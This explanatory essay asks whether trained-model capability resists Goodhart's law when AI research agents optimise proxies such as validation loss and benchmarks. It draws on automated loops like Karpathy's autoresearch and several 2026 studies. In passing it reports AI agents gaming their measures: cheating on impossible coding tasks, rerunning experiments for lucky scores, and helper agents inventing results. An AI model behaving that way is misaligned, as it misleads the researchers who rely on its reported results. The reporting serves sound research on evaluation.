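# Trained-model capability as a target for automated AI research: does it resist Goodhart's law?

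## What automated capabilities research tries to improve, and how measures fail

Automated capabilities research is the use of AI systems to make AI systems more capable. Most of it is ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing training code, preparing data, running experiments and interpreting the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, uses "AI R&D" for any scientific or engineering work that improves what AI systems can do. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and reports machine-learning experiments with little or no human help.

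The agent tries to improve trained-model capability, meaning what a trained model can do across the tasks people care about. Nobody can observe capability directly, so the agent works towards a measure that stands in for it, such as an error rate, a test score or even a company's revenue. Any such measure can improve while capability stays the same. Some writers expect this to happen less in AI research than elsewhere, because they think a false gain shows as soon as someone uses the model.

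Agents now do a good deal of the work at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that this ratio counts agents' running time, so it does not show that research output has tripled. An agent that spends a day on failed experiments adds as much to the ratio as one that finds something. Success rates are more informative. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding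 Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the model does most of the work. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that this share was 26%. A Chinese-language report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, adds that the share was under 1% in February, that about 30,000 agents were running at once in August, and that Claude was fully autonomous in none of the work the company measured. People still direct the work, but with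 that many agents they can closely check only a small part of the results and have to rely on scores for much of the sorting.

### One round of the loop

In an automated research loop, a research agent repeatedly changes a training recipe or system, measures the result and keeps what scores better. The best-known example is autoresearch, a small loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026. The agent edits one file that sets how a small language model is designed and how it learns. The program then trains the model for exactly five minutes and computes its prediction error on text it has not trained on. If the error fell, the program keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old file, and the agent tries another change. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, according to turab45 in *karpathy/autoresearch*. Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst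 calls this pattern "the Karpathy Loop" and lists its parts as one file the agent may change, one objectively testable metric and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The metric matters most, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loop's success to how unambiguous it is, since anyone can see whether the error fell.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, write the rule out formally. Let P be the current training code, P′ the same code with the agent's edit, and m the score, with higher meaning better. The loop keeps the edit if

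m(P′) − m(P) > ε

where ε is a small margin meant to cover random variation between runs. Everything the loop learns about the world passes through m.

Most edits fail to improve the result. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three tasks for 1,197 trials and kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. In one task, agents had a fixed time to train a small language model. One agent found a central calculation running on slow code and switched it to a faster version, and later edits used the saved time to train on more text. Over 200 trials, the model's score on CORE, a combined result over a set of language tasks, rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244. This gain is easier to believe than an unexplained one because at least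 part of it can be traced to a cause. Many gains have no such explanation, and the loop keeps them by the same rule.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People now use the name more broadly to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

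This needs no cheating. Write each recipe's score as

M = G + e

where G is the true gain in capability and e is error. Whoever picks the recipe with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for high e. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that all make no difference whatever, and that luck moves each score by about one point either way (a standard deviation of one, on the usual bell curve). The best of the hundred will still come out some 2.5 points ahead on average, all of it error. If true gains vary as much as luck does, the winner comes out about 3.5 points ahead and half of that is real. More generally, when G and e are independent and both follow bell curves around zero, the share of the winner's measured gain that one should expect to be real is

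Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

and trying more edits does nothing to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Training the model again from a different random seed removes only some of the error. A recipe that happens to suit the particular text or questions in a test will suit them again on the second run, so the repeated result seems to confirm the whole gain, including the part that comes only from suiting that test.

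Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection for error from three other ways a measure can fail: optimization can push into a region where the earlier relation between measure and goal no longer holds, an intervention can itself break that relation, and an agent with its own goals can exploit the measure. The last is close to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to show. The crudest example is a training script that prints a better score than the model earned.

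He and colleagues looked for the effect in loops like Karpathy's. They ran agents on four language tasks and compared the gain on the score the agent was optimizing with the gain on other tests of related skills. By round 300, the gain on the optimized score was 2.0 to 2.6 times the gain on the other tests. In the task that trained a small language model from scratch, prediction error fell by 0.142 on the text that the loop used for scoring and by 0.058 on text from other sources, so about two fifths of the gain carried over. The other tests differed in kind from the loop's own, so even a real but specialised improvement would have shrunk somewhat, and the missing three fifths are not all fake. Still, treating the loop's score as a measure of general ability would have overstated the gain by more than a factor of two.

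### The measures, from the cheapest to the most wanted

Validation loss is a model's average prediction error on text kept out of training. It is quick to measure and takes little compute. Karpathy's loop gets a reading after five minutes on one graphics chip. In one of their tasks, Ning and colleagues allowed ten minutes on eight data-centre chips; a single agent ran 2.26 trials an hour, and ten specialised agents together ran 18.15. A lower loss means that the model predicts that sort of text better, but not necessarily that it can follow an instruction or finish a piece of work, or that the same edit would help a much larger model.

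A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as school mathematics problems with known answers. Running one typically adds minutes or hours to the training time, and the score is informative only if the model can already do some of the tasks. The score measures a skill that somebody wants, but only that skill. Public test questions also leak into training data, either verbatim or as close copies. This is called contamination, and it can raise the score of a model that has learned nothing else useful.

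People therefore judge models on an evaluation suite, a set of benchmarks used together. Running a suite takes as long as running all its benchmarks, often hours or days for a large model. It exposes narrow gains, because a trick that raises one score often leaves the others unchanged. But adding benchmarks doesn't correct a fault they all share. For example, Toner and colleagues observe that AI evaluations drastically under-represent "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with and no clear test of success.

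With a hidden test, the research agent never sees the questions and gets no scores from them while it works. Running the test takes little computing, but people have to write new tasks, keep them secret, and wait for results, since the test is most trustworthy when used only once, at the end. He et al. kept two sets of tests apart for this reason. In one version of their loop, a program checked scores on the first set every ten rounds and could undo the agent's recent edits based on them, so they call that set a validation signal. No part of the loop read the second set, and they scored each run on it only once. Keeping a test secret stops an agent from tuning to its questions, but those questions may still be a poor measure of the capability researchers want to improve.

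Performance in real use means how well a model does the work people give it. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A model can evidently rank first on a set of benchmarks and still be inadequate at a job. Such a trial takes skilled people's time, since they must set the tasks and judge the answers, and it covers only one workplace. Evidence from ordinary users takes weeks or months to build up, and it reflects the surrounding software and the user's skill as well as the model's ability.

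Companies already track their revenue, so using it as a measure requires no extra data collection. However, it is reported monthly or quarterly and also depends on price, marketing, chip supply and what competitors do, so it can't isolate the effect of a single edit to a training recipe. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) uses revenue as a sign of AI progress. Todd acknowledges that price can diverge from value, but thinks it would most likely fall below value because open-source competition is fierce. Todd puts the growth in leading AI companies' revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026.

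The last target is usefulness in building the next model, which a self-feeding research process ultimately needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Such evidence takes a lot of time and labor to gather. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff at about two and a half full-time people. The central estimate rested on an index of benchmark scores, so even this assessment depended on an evaluation suite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses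 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. A model can also be very good at research engineering and still be poor at everything that AI research doesn't require.

A loop that runs a hundred experiments a night only has time to measure validation loss and perhaps run a quick benchmark. Agents therefore optimize the measures furthest from what people want, and slower measures serve as occasional checks. How useful a gain is then depends largely on transfer, the extent to which an improvement on one test or at one model size also appears on other tests, at other sizes or in real use.

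### Three questions about a false gain

People debating whether capability resists Goodhart's law often conflate three questions: whether the measure is hard to fake, whether anyone detects the fake, and whether they detect it early enough to matter.

How hard a measure is to fake depends a good deal on who controls the measurement. An agent that can edit the code reporting its own running time can fake that time with one line. Ning and colleagues prevented this by timing with a script outside the agents' files, but an agent in such a set-up could still tune its recipe to the quirks of one test.

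Detecting a faked result takes a second measurement that doesn't share the first one's weakness. A measure that is hard to fake may therefore do more harm than an easily faked one if people trust it and routinely run this check only on the easily faked one.

How soon a false gain is caught also matters. The checking program in He and colleagues' loop ran every ten rounds and undid edits 2.7 times per run on average, so a large false gain had little time to mislead the agent. If a laboratory had discovered the same false gain only after training a large model on the recipe, it would already have spent the money, and dozens of later edits would have been built on the bad one.

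A false gain is self-limiting if it does not help later rounds of research, and self-correcting if someone also finds and removes it. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark is no better at designing the next experiment, so its false gain is self-limiting, but the recipe that produced it may stay in use for months. Even if false gains are discovered once people use a model, it is still unclear how easily an agent can produce them and how much research happens before anyone notices.

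## The case that model performance is hard to fake

The case for trained-model capability as a robust target comes mostly from people who worry about whether AI agents will speed up alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend) as much as capabilities research. Several suspect the agents won't, because researchers can usually tell when a model has become more capable but often can't tell when it has become safer.

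### Three ways of judging research

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether one clear figure improved. The standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", which includes biology and physics, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record on such questions, partly because experiments keep contradicting wrong ideas and partly because people are fairly reliable at checking mathematics.

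Conceptual research has neither of these aids. A philosopher or futurist argues for a view, and no result arrives in time to settle whether the view is right. The label depends on how people judge the work, regardless of how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Much capabilities research is famously "number-go-up" work, meaning that it tries to raise a measured score, and Karpathy's loop does only this. Some people conclude that progress in AI is uniquely easy, because almost any number can serve as a target if it is hard enough to raise. Carlsmith doubts this in a footnote and expects that this view leaves out much of what capabilities work involves.

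### The argument in five premises

No single writer sets out the whole argument for robustness. Put together from several, it runs as follows.

1. Researchers test the product itself. They run the model they have trained and see how well it does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, point out that the properties capabilities researchers aim for are generally easy to measure.
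2. The result is a number, and researchers can get it cheaply and often. This is Carlsmith's number-go-up research. Bowkis and colleagues describe the tight cycle it allows, in which researchers train, test against a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.
3. A failed attempt usually does little harm, so researchers can try again. In Carlsmith's words, "The training run fails; you pick yourself up; you try again."
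4. A poor idea eventually shows as a poor model. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, grants that a research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but expects its worth to appear in benchmark results in the end.
5. Outside measures stand behind the benchmarks. Griffin suggests profit as a check on work that nobody can score directly. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay proposed revenue from AI and, later on, the world's output of chips and electricity.

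If all five hold, a false gain is hard to produce and doesn't last long. The writers make the weaker claim that capabilities research is easier to judge than alignment research, and none of them says that benchmarks are impossible to game.

Griffin's note, written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why safe failure matters so much to the argument. It is often hard to get feedback that is both direct and safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish harms nobody but may not predict what the drug does in a person. Griffin thinks this trade-off is mild for AI built to do economically useful work. More direct tests carry more financial and legal risk, but a company can move towards them gradually, and even an irresponsible one could probably learn something from several attempts. This claim covers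 only the feedback, and a laboratory could follow safe feedback faithfully and still build a dangerous system.

The premises support different conclusions. Testing the product itself makes a gain harder to fake. If poor ideas produce poor models and customers stop paying for them, somebody discovers the fake. The safety of failure makes mistakes tolerable but doesn't help prevent or expose fake gains.

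Retries that are safe and take few resources can even make matters worse, because each one is another chance for a useless edit to score well by luck. Among the useless edits in the earlier example, the best of 10,000 would appear about 3.9 points better, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. A laboratory could use its measurements to recheck old gains, but the rule of keeping whatever scores better uses them to test new edits.

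### The comparison with alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, where they may not. They argue that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks because its most important question is whether a powerful model will do serious harm once people rely on it, and nobody can safely observe that. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply about the real system, and no later measurement corrects that judgement before it matters.

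Other sciences also rely on fallible judgement, but they correct their mistakes through iteration. The paper's example is the aether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers can't count on correcting their mistakes this way, because they might have to deploy a dangerous model to find out that its safety assessment was too optimistic. Griffin observes that nobody could fix a misaligned superintelligence by updating its weights after its release had caused a catastrophe.

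A second difficulty arises when researchers combine their evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe, but all rest on the same theory of how models behave. If, for example, each paper independently had a one-in-five chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance is one in five. Ten benchmarks written in the same style have the same weakness, but people can also test a capable model by putting it to work and seeing whether it can do the job.

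*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post of January 2026, estimates how easily AI could speed up five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up. For feedback quality, the capabilities areas average 7.5 and the safety areas 3.4. Training efficiency scores highest, at 9.12, and alignment theory lowest, at 1.38. The weighted overall scores are 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research, so the forecaster predicts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does.

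The figures are opinions, since the forecaster spent about a week on the question and averaged their own ratings with those of three AI models. Good feedback makes work easier to judge, but the work can still be slow for other reasons. For example, research on better algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, scores 7.5 for feedback but only 5.37 overall, below three of the five safety areas. The forecaster thinks this work depends so heavily on computing power that extra researchers would help it little.

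This argument is comparative, and model performance could be harder to game than other targets while still being fairly easy to game. Suppose reviewers miss nine in ten false results in one field and three in ten in another. Review works far better in the second field, but nearly a third of false results there still get through.

The two fields also overlap, because some alignment research has scores to improve too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, all of which public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score. The paper warns that these scores are only proxies for how a model behaves once deployed. It also tested only three areas for lost abilities (mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions), so a method may have damaged others unnoticed. A capabilities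 gain reported on a few benchmarks would need much the same warnings.

A clear criterion for success doesn't stop an agent from cheating either. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Impossible tasks are the worst case, because an agent has no honest way to pass them, but these tasks had the clear success criteria that the robustness argument relies on.

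### Where the premises are weaker than they look

The claim that researchers test the product itself is truer of a finished model than of a research loop. The five-minute model in Karpathy's loop stands in for a larger one and will never reach a customer. Even for a finished model, a benchmark tests only a sample of what the model can do. Griffin writes in a footnote that the line between alignment and capabilities is blurry, and that here it marks the difference between getting what you want and getting what you can measure. By that definition, capabilities research covers only what can be measured, and it is an open question how much of what people want from a model can be measured.

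A reader who commented on the January forecast argued that measuring performance gets slower as models improve. If a model can already do most tasks that take a week, researchers would naturally test whether an edit has improved it by setting harder tasks, each of which might run for a week or more. Testing 100 edits one after another, on one week-long task each, would take nearly two years. A laboratory would have to find a faster way to run the tests or go back to a quick proxy, which an agent can learn to game.

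The commenter made exceptions for efficiency work and pre-training. Efficiency researchers try to get the same model for less money, so they don't have to measure capability again each time. Pre-training already has a good proxy in perplexity, which is validation loss on another scale. The premise therefore looks strongest for efficiency and pre-training, and weakest for agents that do long tasks.

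A failure in capabilities research may be safe and still expensive. Carlsmith lists bugs, delays and wasted effort as the consequences of a bad result there, whereas after a flawed safety case there may be no second attempt. The contrast is fair, but trying again is much more realistic for small experiments than for large ones. A laboratory that can afford to repeat a five-minute run thousands of times may be able to repeat its largest training run only once or twice.

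Even if poor ideas eventually show up as poor models, this could take a long time. Griffin acknowledges that the rewards may be sparse, meaning that researchers get few results to learn from. Even in physics, 18 years passed between the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and special relativity, which led physicists to abandon the aether. An automated loop can make thousands of edits that build on a mistake in far less time.

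Revenue is an even slower measure. Carlsmith points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a business strategy made money, and that there are few cases to learn from. Chips and electricity are physical quantities, so they are probably harder to inflate than a test score, but they are even further removed from any single edit to a training recipe. A false gain could stay in a recipe for years without visibly affecting a country's electricity output.

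Carlsmith also concedes that capabilities research already suffers from these problems. Models game the kinds of coding tasks that make up such research. They can also flatter, so someone who asks an AI for an overall plan to build more advanced AI may get one that fits their mistaken beliefs and then fails. Part of capabilities research is also normal science. People have to think of hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which experiments deserve the computing time, and they have no score at that point to show whether they have chosen well.

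### Research that no score judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work of this kind using what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, and gave an agent each paper's central question. They then asked the original authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

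One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a tabular model has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, GPUs for experiments and, according to Kirgis and colleagues, $3,000 of credit for running the model.

The authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper scored 1. The detector agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Twelve of the team's collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

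The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The problems came later. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and did not change course again. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

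Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant reward hacking, although 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about cherry-picking had expected the agents to do it. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments contradicted them. In one run, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

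The robustness argument is about poor ideas that look good, but the main error in the shadow evaluations was the opposite. Ideas that experts found promising looked poor because the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. Some of those ideas may really have been poor, but the tests weren't good enough to tell. A research loop can make the same mistake when it discards an edit after five minutes of training. No later test exposes the mistake, because nobody ever builds the better model.

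The agents had no score to raise, so they turned to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until nobody could call the papers dishonest, but they left the basic faults in place. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a program that rejects everything would have been right both times.

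Human reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice run an experiment in which two committees separately reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Validation loss is much more consistent, because the same model on the same text gives practically the same number every time, but it doesn't measure whether a research question was worth asking.

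Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had themselves answered the question in a different way. The team repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, though that agent overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, while the others had underspent. The results date from mid-2026, and the team plans to repeat the work with newer models. More effort had already helped, since earlier trials with the model's reasoning switched off produced papers so weak that the team didn't send them for review.

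How much this matters for AI progress depends on how much of the work no score can judge. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say that nobody has settled this. They expect fast progress where success is easy to verify, as in making existing systems cheaper to run, and doubt that it will lead to explosive progress overall. (They are known for that view, acknowledge that it could influence their research, and recruited collaborators who don't all share it.) They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by

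1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up half the work a hundredfold makes research as a whole about twice as fast, and speeding up nine tenths of it by the same factor makes research about nine times as fast. The robustness argument applies only to the share of the work that can be scored. For the rest, a laboratory has to trust somebody's judgement, and the shadow evaluations give little reason to trust the agents'.

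### Evidence that would support each premise

If testing a model amounts to testing the product, then the recipes that a loop ranks highest should also be the best ones when people use the resulting models, and the gains should keep most of their size. In He and colleagues' small language model, two fifths of the gain carried over, which supports a weak form of the premise but counts against a strong one.

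The argument requires measurements that are repeatable and use few resources. Two runs of the same recipe should differ by much less than the gain reported for an automated research loop. A good test should also use far fewer resources than the edit being tested, even for models that work on one task for days. Laboratories could publish both figures without revealing their recipes.

The premise that failure is safe needs support from a record showing what resources the failed runs used, whether they harmed anyone outside the laboratory, and whether researchers could go back to an earlier training recipe. A failed run that harmed no one but used up the year's computing budget would still count against the premise, because the laboratory couldn't try again.

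Researchers could plant poor ideas to test whether they get caught. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for alignment research, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help. In a capabilities loop, researchers could insert edits that they know raise the score and improve nothing else. They would count how many the loop keeps, how many rounds pass before anyone notices, and how many later edits build on them. Catching most of them within a few rounds would be soon enough, but finding them only after the next large training run would be too late.

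Revenue is the hardest to test, since nobody can trace steady growth to a single edit. A test would need to compare models whose benchmark scores rose without any real improvement with models that did improve, sold at similar prices and at about the same time. If customers moved to the models that had improved, that would support the argument that revenue tracks real improvement.

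## Choosing the number to improve: validation loss, small models and scale

Validation loss comes closest to meeting the requirements of the robustness argument among the measures that are practical in a fast loop. It measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pre-training teaches the model to do.

It is also hard for a model to get a good score through overconfidence or luck. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.61. Being more confident than the evidence justifies therefore raises a model's loss on average. Lucky guesses mostly cancel out because the final score is an average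 over a great many tokens. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents worked on Karpathy's task, the held-out text contained about 21 million tokens.

A lower validation loss means a better recipe only if the researchers use the same held-out text, unit of measurement, compute budget and random seed across experiments.

### What has to stay fixed

Some text is easier to predict than other text, so an agent that could choose its own test text could improve its score by picking something repetitive. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) therefore tests every candidate on the same numbered file of web text. Changing the text makes old and new scores incomparable even when nobody is cheating. In March 2026 nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small language models from start to finish, switched to a different collection of training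 text, and its validation loss fell from 0.746 to 0.719. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy warns readers not to compare the two figures, because the validation text had changed as well. The evidence that the new training data was better came from task scores, not from the drop in loss.

The unit matters because models cut text into tokens differently. Short tokens are easier to predict than long ones, so loss per token flatters a model that uses short ones. Bits per byte removes this advantage by dividing by the amount of text covered:

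bits per byte = (loss in nats per token) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. A byte is roughly one character of English. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. Its score is 3.0 / (0.693 × 4.5), or 0.96 bits per byte. A second model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token and tokens averaging 3.6 bytes scores 2.5 / (0.693 × 3.6), or 1.00. The second model is about 4% worse at predicting text, even though its loss per token is 17% lower. If the target were loss per token, an agent could get a large false gain just by splitting text into shorter tokens.

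Longer training nearly always lowers the loss, so researchers also have to hold the training budget fixed. If they limit clock time, both faster code and better learning can lower the loss. Some of the seven improvements that *AutoScientists* kept worked by fitting more training steps into five minutes. If they limit the number of steps instead, speed doesn't affect the result, so a method that makes each step much slower can still reach the lowest loss.

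Finally, the same recipe gives a slightly different model each time. Karpathy trained one nanochat recipe seven times, and the models scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677 on CORE, the combined task score mentioned earlier. Their average, 0.2571, just beat the target of 0.2565 (the score of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2), but three runs fell short. Karpathy finds validation loss smoother than CORE as long as the data stays the same. Even so, many edits change the loss so little that the difference could be due to chance.

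Using the same seed every time doesn't fully remove luck from the comparison, because an edit changes the calculation and the same starting numbers can then lead to a better or worse score by chance. Averaging over several seeds is safer. It also makes it harder for an agent to rerun nearly the same experiment until it gets a lucky score. Owen and Bye (2026) caught two models doing this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

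### Karpathy's loop, and what happened on a larger model

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) controls most of these conditions by dividing the work among three files. A person writes the first, which holds the agent's instructions in plain English. The second prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody is supposed to change it. The agent edits the third and may change anything in it, including the model's size and internal design, the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) and the optimizer (the rule for turning errors into updates).

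*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives its agents the same task and forbids them to change the time limit, the data, the tokenizer, the amount of text used for scoring or the scoring function, or to install new software. A run that crashes or overruns counts as a failure unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug.

The program scores each five-minute run in bits per byte. Karpathy's rule is to keep an edit if that figure improves, with no margin for random variation. Because of the time limit, the loop searches for the best model that this particular chip can train in five minutes, and Karpathy warns that people with different hardware can't compare their scores.

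According to Fortune, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The agent found them using a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them together to a 24-layer model. He measured how long training on eight data-centre chips took to match GPT-2's CORE score. The time fell by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This is good evidence that the gains were real. The model was twice as deep, and the measure was a set of 22 task evaluations rather than the loss that the agent had been lowering. Karpathy ran the new recipe five times, and the average CORE score was 0.2690, well above the target. But he tested all 20 edits together, so the result can't show that each one helped. On the larger model, some may have had no effect, or done harm that the others outweighed.

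One setting in the same project did not carry over to larger models. Karpathy had chosen a batch size of about half a million tokens on the 12-layer model and used it on larger ones. A 26-layer model did better with a million, and the change helped cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.91 hours to 2.76. Karpathy then worked out a formula that sets the batch size from the model's depth. Proposed changes to nanochat must now work at every depth, which is a stricter rule than the loop's.

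The 24-layer model is also tiny. Training one costs around $48, and Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. So the experiment suggests that small-scale results hold when depth doubles once, but a leading laboratory would need its results to hold over a far larger range of scale.

Karpathy thinks the method should work for any measure that is fairly efficient to evaluate, including one that researchers can estimate by training a smaller network. Such an estimate is useful only if the smaller network's results hold for the larger one. Autoresearch forbids its agent to change the training data, which makes the measure harder to game but also puts some of the best improvements out of reach. The largest recent improvement on nanochat's leaderboard, which people found, came from new training data that cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

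### Ten thousand runs against a fixed loss

A larger experiment instead fixed the loss and measured how much training it took to reach it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company's agents competed in a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The contest fixes the data and the model's design. Competitors change the optimizer and a few related settings, and whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps wins. To discourage submissions that rely on a lucky random seed, the contest accepts only results that are statistically distinguishable from noise.

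The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the step count to 2,930, compared with the human record of 2,990. The gain was only 2%, but it passed a check for luck after a very long search, which is a point in favour of a fixed loss target.

The logs show weaknesses in how the agents searched. They kept adding components and seldom tried removing any. When they did a thorough round of removals on the best recipe and readjusted some settings, they saved about 20 more steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. Some of the components they had kept were making the recipe worse. A loop that keeps whatever scores better can accumulate such components without any cheating, because an edit that helped when the agent accepted it may hurt after the rest of the recipe changes.

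The agents also dropped some ideas too soon. They sometimes tried a new optimizer without readjusting the learning rate, which sets how much the model's weights change at each update. Prime Intellect doubts that all the rejected ideas should have been rejected. In a separate round that allowed only new ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

### How often the small winner wins at a larger size

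Researchers have measured transfer from small models to large ones most carefully for training data, where they can train a small and a large model on each of many datasets and compare the rankings. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the term "decision accuracy" for the share of dataset pairs in which the same dataset gives the better model at both sizes, and random guessing would score 50%.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and scored each model by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections, the one that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. The paper also tested eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating to the largest, but none predicted the better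 collection more accurately than using a single small size with the same compute.

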